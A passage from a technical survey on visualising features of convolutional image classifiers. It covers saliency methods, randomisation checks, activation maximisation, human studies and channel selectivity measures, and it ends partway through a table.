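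Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a layer's output together with the switches, the masks or both. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. So the switches carry much information about the photograph. They compare this to the phase of a Fourier transform, which records the positions of the waves that make up an image but not their strengths. If one keeps the phase and randomises the strengths, the edges of the picture are still recognisable.

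In a test on 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, they used the maps from AlexNet to separate the object from the background. The table gives the average overlap with the true outline (the area shared by the two regions, divided by the area they cover together):

| Source of the map | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1% |
| Combined method | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob in the middle of the picture | 46.3% |

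The deconvnet did hardly better than a blob that does not depend on the photograph, and it labelled a smaller share of pixels correctly (75.9% against 79.0%).

These results weaken the occlusion check by Zeiler and Fergus. If another channel's projection from the same place looks much the same, it would pass the check too. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that the photograph already represents the unit before any back-projection, because the researchers chose it for strongly activating that unit. Much of the apparent selectivity of such displays may therefore come from the ranking of patches. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not repeat the original experiment exactly because they could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's version of AlexNet. Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than the published ones.

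One could test the grass example by projecting a different channel back from the same position. If grass appears again, the projection is no evidence about what the first channel detects. A more direct test would be to cover the grass and the foreground object separately and compare how much the activation drops each time.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain how an untrained network can produce a clear picture. They consider one convolutional layer with many random filters, followed by ReLU and a layer of random weights that computes the class scores.

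Let $y$ be a patch of the photograph and $w$ a filter whose weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The forward rule keeps only filters that respond to the patch, which are those with $w\cdot y>0$. By the argument for the spike-triggered average with white noise, with filter and patch exchanged, the parts of these filters perpendicular to $y$ cancel in the average. The parts along $y$ are all positive, which leaves

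$$
\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},
$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of the active filters is thus a copy of the patch, scaled to a fixed length. Adding up the copies from all positions approximately redraws the photograph, though it should even out the contrast, since every patch gets the same length.

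For the copies to add up, the signals arriving from above must all have the same sign. Guided backpropagation ensures this by removing negative signals. With the plain gradient, positive and negative signals cancel and the result is noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network, because it includes the filters that did not respond, and the average over all filters is zero. With max pooling, the deconvnet behaves almost like guided backpropagation, because the largest value in a block is usually positive and so the switches mostly select filters that did respond.

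Experiments matched these predictions. With 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat. After Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer, so did the deconvnet. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced fine details of the photograph. This recovery depends on small filters, because averaging a moderate number of them is enough to recover a small patch. In a network without convolution, where every hidden unit is connected to all the pixels, even 70,000 hidden units gave a poorer picture than 64 filters in the convolutional network.

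The theory assumes random filters, so it applies only approximately to trained networks, where guided backpropagation reproduces some parts of the photograph and omits others. Nie and colleagues mixed trained and random layers and found that the trained convolutional layers determine which parts are omitted, while training the later layers makes little difference. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

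Nie and colleagues and Mahendran and Vedaldi seem to disagree about the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues found that, averaged over 10,000 images, changing the class altered the gradient map far more than it altered the other two kinds of picture, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change in any of them. The disagreement may come from how they measured change. Nie and colleagues added up the differences between individual pixels, so a new pattern of speckles counts as a large change even if the speckles cover the same object. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures by eye, where the object's location stands out most. If so, the chosen output affects the fine detail of a gradient map, while its general outline depends mostly on the photograph.

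### The randomisation checks

Adebayo and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a standard test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, block by block from the output down to the image, and compared the map with the original at each of 17 steps.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed almost no change, even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for the gradient multiplied by the input and for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph before multiplying. In a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible in both kinds of map after several blocks had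 been randomized. But the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero when positive and negative values were counted separately. The shape survives because the gradient is multiplied by the photograph itself, so a map of absolute values can look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradients and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of the network trained on the correct labels. The guided maps changed somewhat, but still marked plausible parts of the pictures.

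Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that fail to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines an image without any training, and show how a network can act like one. In a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image, passes the test. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that in the randomised network it becomes a noisy edge detector instead of producing pure noise.

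*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map for a trained network will mark that object, but a map for a random network may mark it too. The paper's experiments therefore use pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer one method to the other.

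This is a fair criticism of the original checks, but it doesn't solve the problem for single units. The two networks were trained differently, and Nie and colleagues had already found that trained convolutional layers affect what guided backpropagation leaves out. A map can therefore differ between a digit network and a shape network and still be nearly the same for two channels of one network. Interpreting a channel requires a method that distinguishes it from its neighbours. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this directly, and the methods did poorly.

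Randomisation has nevertheless become a routine check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the first to a transformer image classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper infers that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That inference is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. A ranking of patches would also pass the test easily, because random weights give different activations, but a viewer's label for the patches could still be wrong.

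### Choosing examples by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues combine the two approaches: they use a backward pass to choose the example images as well as to mark the important parts of them. Their starting point is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and receives $a_iw_{ij}$ from each unit $i$ below it, the share of unit $i$ is

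$$
R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_m a_mw_{mj}}\,R_j .
$$

A unit with relevance 10 that received contributions of 6 and 2 from two inputs passes 7.5 to the first input and 2.5 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of a single channel in the layer of interest, sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and continues down to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the photograph contributed to this class through that channel.

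The examples for a channel are then the images in which it had the highest relevance, not the highest activation. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives each unit its activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score. For channel $c$ and class $y$, the score of an image is therefore

$$
\sum_{p,q}a_c(p,q)\,\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial a_c(p,q)},
$$

in place of the maximum of $a_c$. Suppose a channel has an activation of 9 in a photograph of a lawn, where the gradient for "lawn" is 0.1, and an activation of 5 in a photograph of a safe, where the gradient for "safe" is 2. The lawn ranks higher by activation. By relevance the safe is far ahead, with 10 against 0.9, because the network makes more use of the channel there.

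Their main case also involves safes. In one ImageNet photograph of a safe, the relevance map of a VGG-16 highlighted a horizontal band with a watermark on it. Achtibat and colleagues looked up the most relevant channels in that area. The examples with the highest activation suggested that these channels respond to white strokes in general, while those with the highest relevance showed white strokes in written characters. The team then searched for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was relevant, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers.

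The same channel also detected legitimate features, such as a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it could harm recognition of those classes. The researchers also switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. These channels had helped the network recognise this safe, but it still recognised the safe without them.

Relevance can also separate channels whose top patches look alike. Four channels of another VGG-16 all responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps for the same photograph were partly similar. Two that preferred round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop". One that preferred the layout of a keyboard did the opposite. The fourth had little relevance for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". A ranking by activation would give all four much the same label and would not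 show how the network uses their differences.

A drawback of this method is that its examples depend on the class as well as the channel, so a channel can have a different set for every class. The method omits images that excite the channel strongly but do not affect the class score, although these may be the best evidence of what the channel detects. The maps that mark the important parts also warrant some caution, because the basic rule is close to gradient times input, the product in which the junco stayed visible after randomisation.

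Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture as a clue, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. The table shows how often participants were right:

| Explanation | Border mattered | Border did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
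| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw concept relevance with examples gave the most correct answers but found the explanations the least clear. Since only this group saw example images, the study does not show whether choosing the examples by relevance helped. Examples with the highest activation, marked in the same way, might have worked as well.

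## Synthesised images compared with real patches

Ranking by activation and ranking by relevance both choose from existing photographs, whereas activation maximisation builds a new image. A program starts from a blank or noisy picture and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the chosen unit's activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They first considered looking up the dataset images that excite a unit most, but did not know how many to keep or how to find out what those images have in common. They then realised that they could search beyond the dataset.

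### Gradient ascent on the pixels

A saliency map displays the gradient of the activation, while activation maximisation uses it to change the image. At each step, the program computes the gradient for every pixel and adds a small multiple of it to the picture. Without some limit, the activation could grow simply because the contrast grows. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who applied the method to the class scores of a convolutional network in 2013, subtracted a penalty on the size of the image:

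$$
x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big(f(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2\big),\qquad
x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\big(\nabla f(x)-2\lambda x\big).
$$

Here $f$ is the activation, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. For a first-layer unit before its ReLU, the gradient of $f$ is always the filter $w$, so gradient ascent ends at $w/(2\lambda)$, a scaled copy of the filter. Deeper units have no such formula, so the program has to find the image by gradient ascent.

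The edge unit $f=|x_1-x_2|$, whose output does not depend on the third pixel, shows one advantage and two drawbacks of the method. With $\lambda=1/4$, $\eta=1/2$ and a random start at (0.1, 0, 0.8), the first step leads to (0.575, −0.5, 0.6), and further steps approach (2, −2, 0). The penalty drives the third pixel towards zero, although it was bright in both of the top photographs and looked like part of the preference. But the opposite edge, (−2, 2, 0), is an equally good solution, and the program finds it only from a start where $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$. It cannot find either edge from a completely blank picture, because both ReLUs inside the unit output zero and pass back no gradient.

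Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. They found this surprising because the activation of a third-layer unit could have many separate peaks. However, their networks were not convolutional and worked on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs only 12 pixels wide.

### Noise and its remedies

For a deep classifier of photographs, the plain method produces an image full of fine noise that excites the unit strongly but shows almost nothing recognisable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate this noise to adversarial examples, such as the altered panda image that VGG-16 misclassified as a fur hat. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to each value along its gradient can add up to a large change in the activation. The objective doesn't favour a few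 large shapes over thousands of specks. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the patterns, but they trace part of them to strides and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

One remedy is to suppress fine detail, either by blurring the image at each step or by penalising its total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. This also weakens genuine edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to produce more recognisable images.

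Another way to reduce fine noise is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A checkerboard's effect depends on how its pixels line up with the network's strides, so a shift of one pixel can ruin it, while a wheel remains recognisable after the same shift. Olah and colleagues combine these changes with describing the image as a sum of waves scaled to have equal energy, which makes gradient ascent produce much less fine noise. Their recipe takes 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%. *SALVE* (2025) still uses a recipe of this kind, starting from noise and combining random transformations with penalties on total variation and on the squared norm.

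The strongest remedy is a learned image prior. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), a second network, the generator, restricts the search to images that look almost real. But as Olah and colleagues note, it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

### One unit or a whole channel

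The program can maximise the activation of a single unit or the mean activation of a whole channel. For a single unit, pixels outside the receptive field have zero gradient, so in layer 7 of ResNet-34 a pattern forms only within a square of 59 × 59 pixels. For the channel mean, all 3,136 units contribute to the gradient, and the pattern repeats across the whole image.

The repeated pattern in an image synthesised for a whole channel may not be what any single unit prefers. The receptive fields of adjacent units share most of their pixels, so the image is a compromise between them, and a channel that responds to a single thin line might produce a field of stripes. An image synthesised for one unit is therefore comparable to a cropped patch, and one synthesised for a channel to a whole photograph ranked by the channel's mean activation. Olah and colleagues mostly maximised whole channels.

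### What each kind of picture offers

The main argument for synthesis is that it separates what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, so top patches may not show which of the two excites the unit. A synthetic image can contain the eye alone, and it can also contain things that no photograph in the collection shows.

Real patches are typical of the network's inputs, and a page of them shows variety. Synthesis usually gives one extreme example, which can mislead. For one channel of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues synthesised an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then added a diversity term, which rewards several images for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond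 mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the channel most strongly broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The second reading would have been hard to check without the photographs, because the diversity term can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on one scale, from unconstrained synthesis to a search through a dataset. The search maximises the same activation under the strictest constraint, since it can only choose images that already exist. As the constraint tightens, the images become more realistic, but they again include misleading features that merely appear alongside what the unit detects.

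A dataset search needs fewer runs of the network than synthesis when more than about 20 channels are studied. One pass over 50,000 photographs scores every channel, while synthesis takes 2,560 steps to make one picture of one channel. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists the computation needed to run many images among the drawbacks of a dataset search, but this favours synthesis only when few channels are studied.

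### Which photograph will excite the channel?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict a channel's response. Participants saw two new photographs, one from near the top of the channel's ranking and one from the bottom, and chose which would excite the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a guide, they had reference images for the channel, either synthetic ones made with Olah and colleagues' recipe or photographs from the ImageNet validation set.

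The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels of InceptionV1. The second had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80 channels. It also varied the number of reference images and whether they included images that excite the channel least. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors:

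| Experiment and reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Second: 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Second: 1 strongest | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment were close to chance. Synthetic images therefore carry some information about how a channel responds to photographs, but real examples carry more. In that experiment, participants shown photographs were also more confident than those shown synthetic images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were slightly better for channels that looked especially interpretable than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

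Photographs may have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to show how a network treats natural images, which is a fair answer for most uses. The test was also easy because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the ranking, so the accuracies are close to an upper limit. People may do much worse on photographs from the middle of the ranking.

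*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a different problem with such tasks. If the weakest images all show corn, a participant can rule out the photograph of corn without knowing what the channel detects. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongest images with uninformative ones, so that anyone who still scores above 50% must be using the weakest images. This shortcut may well have raised the scores in the conditions with 18 reference images. But it can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because they also led to better scores when participants saw only one strongly activating image.

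### Which part of the photograph matters?

Synthesised images are supposed to be especially good at isolating causes, so a fairer test might ask people to predict the effect of an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) started with a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more.

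The study recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, who each answered 18 main questions. Participants who saw nine synthetic reference images were right 67 ± 4% of the time, compared with 60 ± 3% for those who saw no references. Participants scored between 66% and 67% when the references were photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the decisive area. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so lack of effort or skill is unlikely to explain the low scores.

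Simple rules that ignore the channel were almost as accurate. Choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible is correct about 63% of the time, as is choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. The reference images thus added about 4 percentage points to the accuracy possible from the photograph alone. Accuracy varied widely between channels and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

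The two experiments don't contradict each other. A viewer may recognise which photographs strongly activate a channel without knowing which part of them the activation depends on, and neither synthesised images nor photographs helped much in identifying that part. Synthesis did not deliver its promised advantage, and photographs lost the lead they had in the first experiment.

Both studies used whole photographs, ranked by the channel's mean activation, so neither directly tested patches cropped to a receptive field. The blurred photographs came closest because they marked the decisive area, but they helped no more than ordinary ones. This result may not hold for early layers, where a crop removes most of the photograph and leaves far less to misinterpret.

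### Newer ways of synthesising images

Both experiments used synthetic images from a single 2017 method, and newer methods produce more natural images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the synthesis with statistics of the features of real images. MACO fixes the amplitudes of an image's spatial frequencies and changes only their phases. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the units that contribute to a prediction. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the words of a prompt until the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion produces images that excite the chosen units. *A Distributional View* argues that such prompts lose information, especially for units inside a network, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss.

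More natural synthesised images could be easier to understand, but the available comparisons do not show that they are more helpful than photographs. Görgün and colleagues describe their images as easier to understand than those of traditional methods, which often contain artefacts or repeated patterns, but this compares one kind of synthesis with another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the covered-square task for output units of three networks. It compared the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, two versions of MACO and a condition without images, but left out real examples. Borowski and colleagues' finding that photographs were more helpful therefore still holds for the 2017 method, and these studies do not show how newer methods would compare with photographs.

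### Networks altered to mislead

A picture can also look clear and be wrong about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit behaves normally on photographs while its synthetic image shows something unrelated. They started with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during synthesis. The following formula captures the wiring of the new unit $A$:

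$$
A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max\big(0,\,F-k(1-E)\big),
$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E=1$ suppresses the first term, so $A$ equals $F$ and responds to feathers. During synthesis, $E=0$ suppresses the second term. The gradient then comes only from $D$, and the program draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to swap the synthesised images of all the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, and used a variant to turn those images into the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes. In a ResNet-50, they needed no classifier, because synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph. They added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range and then override the normal response. All 512 channels of one layer then produced nearly the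 same image, and accuracy did not change.

Such tampering requires access to the network, so it mainly concerns auditors who examine someone else's model. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a related problem by synthesising an image for each class with an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared the activations from these images with those from photographs in every layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

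So a synthetic cat excites the cat unit largely through a different path in the network from a real one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. Their conclusion is convincing about the path, but an image processed along an unusual path can still show the right object, and the participants who scored 82% must have learned something from such images. The check also covered only output units, whose correct labels are known, while people mostly use the method on hidden channels.

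Geirhos and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Suppose we know the images that give a unit its lowest and highest activations, 0 and 1. As one image gradually changes into the other, the activation might stay near 0 until the very end or jump almost to 1 at once, and we can't tell which from the two images alone. For neural networks in general, no method of using these two images to predict a unit's activation on other images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing 0.5. Typical units may be easier to predict. The same limit applies to anyone who looks only at the photographs that activate a unit most, though a dataset also supplies activations for thousands of images in between.

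### Manipulating the top photographs

Real examples can also be made to mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change its channels' top images while keeping its outputs nearly the same. In the fifth convolutional layer, nearly all the top examples they inspected were replaced by other images, often of different things, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same change appeared with images not used in the retraining. In another version, some or all of the top ten images for many channels were of goldfish. Early layers were harder to manipulate, probably because the rest of the network depends on their basic filters.

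The synthetic images barely changed. One of them still suggested cats when most of the channel's top photographs showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that synthesis is more robust, because they had not tried to attack it. Still, a clear mismatch between the synthetic images and the top photographs gives an auditor a reason to look further. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always together with dataset examples. An attacker who knows that auditors compare the two could try to manipulate both.

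Unlike the doughnut, the altered rankings are accurate, because the goldfish really do excite the channel most after the retraining. The viewer's mistake is to assume that the rest of the ranking resembles the top. In the goldfish attack, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings averaged 0.65, which means that much of each channel's earlier behaviour survived further down. A few patches drawn at random from lower ranks could therefore expose a manipulation that the top nine would hide.

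## What the patches show from layer to layer

In a trained image classifier, the early layers respond to simple patterns, and many channels in the later layers respond to objects. Zeiler and Fergus described this progression in 2014 for an AlexNet-type network with five convolutional layers. They displayed the top nine patches for a random selection of channels, next to the corresponding deconvnet projections. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to edges between colours, and those in the third to textures and similar patterns, such as mesh and text. Channels in the fourth layer were more specific to certain classes, and some responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. In the fifth layer, channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

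Part of this progression follows from the layout of the network. Its filters and strides match those of VGG-M, so its receptive fields in layers one to five are 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide. A 27-pixel patch rarely contains a whole dog, so the second layer could hardly have a channel for dogs. But the layout only limits how large a pattern a channel can detect. A fifth-layer channel could still respond to a plain edge in the middle of its field, and so many respond to objects instead because of training.

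Zeiler and Fergus also tested how useful each layer is for telling objects apart. They kept the trained layers fixed and fitted a linear classifier to the output of one layer at a time, using Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Accuracy rose from 24.6% for the first layer to 39.6%, 46.0%, 51.3% and 65.6% for layers two to five. This rise agrees with the patches, although the test measures all the channels of a layer together.

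The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. In patches from a network that has not finished training, the upper layers may therefore look less organised than they will become.

### Smaller filters in the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus also used what they saw in the features to change the network. They had begun with a copy of AlexNet, whose first-layer filters are 11 × 11 pixels with a stride of 4. Many of these filters had learned either very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures for the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when samples lie too far apart.

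For example, suppose a photograph contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands on a different point in the stripes' cycle at each step, and returns to the same point only after five steps, or 20 pixels. In the second layer's input, the stripes therefore appear to repeat every 20 pixels instead of every 5. If the filter moves 2 pixels at a time, the samples are close enough together to represent the true spacing.

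Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new filters were more distinct, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. Classification improved too. The table gives error rates on the ImageNet validation set, where top-5 error counts a photograph as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
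|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Modified network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

This gain can't be attributed to the first layer alone. The modified network also has a stride of 2 in its second convolution, and its third to fifth layers have connections that AlexNet lacks because its designers split it across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus do not report a network in which only the first layer changed. The pictures helped identify a useful change, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fixing the faults they revealed.

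### Object channels without object labels

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the features depend on what the network has to learn. They used two networks from their occlusion experiments, the object network trained on ImageNet and the scene network trained on Places. Places contains 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene classes, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

To find out what each channel detects, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each channel, a worker saw the 60 photographs that activated it most, each reduced to the region that mattered according to occlusion mapping. The worker then had three tasks:

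1. Name the theme that the images have in common, in any words.
2. Mark the images that do not fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six levels of meaning: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

As a quality check, the display included three images that clearly did not belong, and workers had to mark these as misfits before they could submit their answers.

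The precision of a channel is the share of its images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues counted only channels with a precision above 75%, so more than 45 of the 60 images had to fit. About 60% of the channels in each layer passed. The progression they report therefore leaves out the other roughly 40%, for which workers found no theme that fit enough of the images.

Among the channels that passed, those in the first two pooling layers mostly responded to simple elements and colours, and later layers had more channels for objects and scenes. The object network had more channels for parts of objects, while the scene network had more for whole objects. This was surprising because the scene network was trained only on labels for scenes, such as "bedroom", and not on labels for the objects in them, such as "lamp". Its last pooling layer still had six channels for different kinds of lamp,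 nine for people and 15 for buildings. In the object network, 15 of the 256 channels in the same layer responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes.

One explanation is that objects help to identify scenes. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much as possible from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%. They also counted the scene network's channels for each kind of object. This count had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was in a labelled set of scenes, but 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a scene class. Training therefore seems to favour objects that distinguish scenes over objects that are merely common. Even so, 115 of the 256 channels in the last pooling layer did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these may have learned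 textures or parts, or may not have finished learning.

### Measuring selectivity for colour and class

Rafegas and colleagues replaced the workers' descriptions with two numbers that a program can compute for every channel. For each channel in VGG-M, they used up to 100 of the crops that activated it most strongly.

The colour selectivity index comes from the channel's neuron feature, the weighted average of these crops. Each pixel of this average is a point in a colour space with one axis for intensity and two for colour contrasts, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. Let $v$ be the direction along which the pixels vary most and $b$ the intensity axis. The index is the angle between them, divided by 90 degrees:

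$$
\alpha=\frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\frac{b\cdot v}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.
$$

The index is 0 for a picture that varies only from dark to light (an angle of 0 degrees) and 1 for a picture that varies from red to green at constant intensity (90 degrees). Pixels on which the crops agree receive more weight. Crops with different colours have a greyish average and a low index. The index can therefore miss a channel that responds to a red-green edge whichever side is red, because the two colours cancel in the average.

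By this measure, about 40% of the channels in the first layer, 30% in the second and 20% in deeper layers are selective for colour. When Rafegas and colleagues converted a sample of ImageNet photographs to grey, the network's top-1 error rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. This increase may overstate how much the network relies on colour, because grey images differ from the colour photographs it was trained on.

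The class selectivity index measures how many classes the strongest crops come from. First, each class $c$ gets a share of the channel's total activation,

$$
f_c=\frac{\sum_{j\in c}w_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j},
$$

where $w_j$ is the activation of crop $j$ relative to the channel's maximum and $N$ is the number of crops. Then $M$ is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a chosen threshold. The index is

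$$
\gamma=\frac{N-M}{N-1}.
$$

Rafegas and colleagues set the threshold to 1, so $M$ is the number of classes among the crops. If 100 crops all come from one class, $\gamma=99/99=1$. If they come from 20 classes, $\gamma=80/99=0.81$, and if they come from 40, $\gamma=60/99=0.61$. If 100 photographs were drawn at random from 1,000 equally large classes, they would cover about 95 of them, and $\gamma$ would be about 0.05.

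No channels in the first layers were selective for class. In the third layer, 5% of the channels were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had a class selectivity index above 0.6, which means their crops came from fewer than about 40 classes, and 20% of the channels had crops from fewer than 20 classes. Deeper layers have fewer channels that are selective for colour and more that are selective for class.

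The threshold of 1 makes the class index sensitive to stray crops. Suppose 81 of a channel's 100 crops show ladybirds and the other 19 each come from a different class. The channel then has 20 classes and scores 0.81, the same as a channel with five crops from each of 20 classes. If all crops have equal weight, a threshold of 0.8 separates the two cases. Ladybirds alone make up more than 80% of the first channel's crops, so it scores 1, while it takes 16 classes to cover 80% of the second channel's crops, so it scores 0.85.

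The index also depends on how specific the labels are. ImageNet has roughly 120 classes for dog breeds, so 100 random dog crops would include about 68 of them. A perfect dog detector that ignored breed would therefore have an index of only 0.32. But Rafegas and colleagues found a channel highly selective for digital clocks in the second layer, where the crops are only 27 pixels wide. Crops this small show little of a clock, so the channel may well respond to a pattern that is common on clock displays. A high index means that the crops share a label, but one still has to look at them to see what else they have in common.

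### The annotators

All three studies found simple features in early layers and more object-related ones in later layers, despite their different methods. Yet each result also depends on who or what supplies the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked this for the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet. They took descriptions that people had written after looking at the top patches and asked other people whether each description was valid. The table counts the channels whose descriptions passed, with the main types of description (the rest are materials and parts):

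| Layer | Channels that passed | Colour | Texture | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
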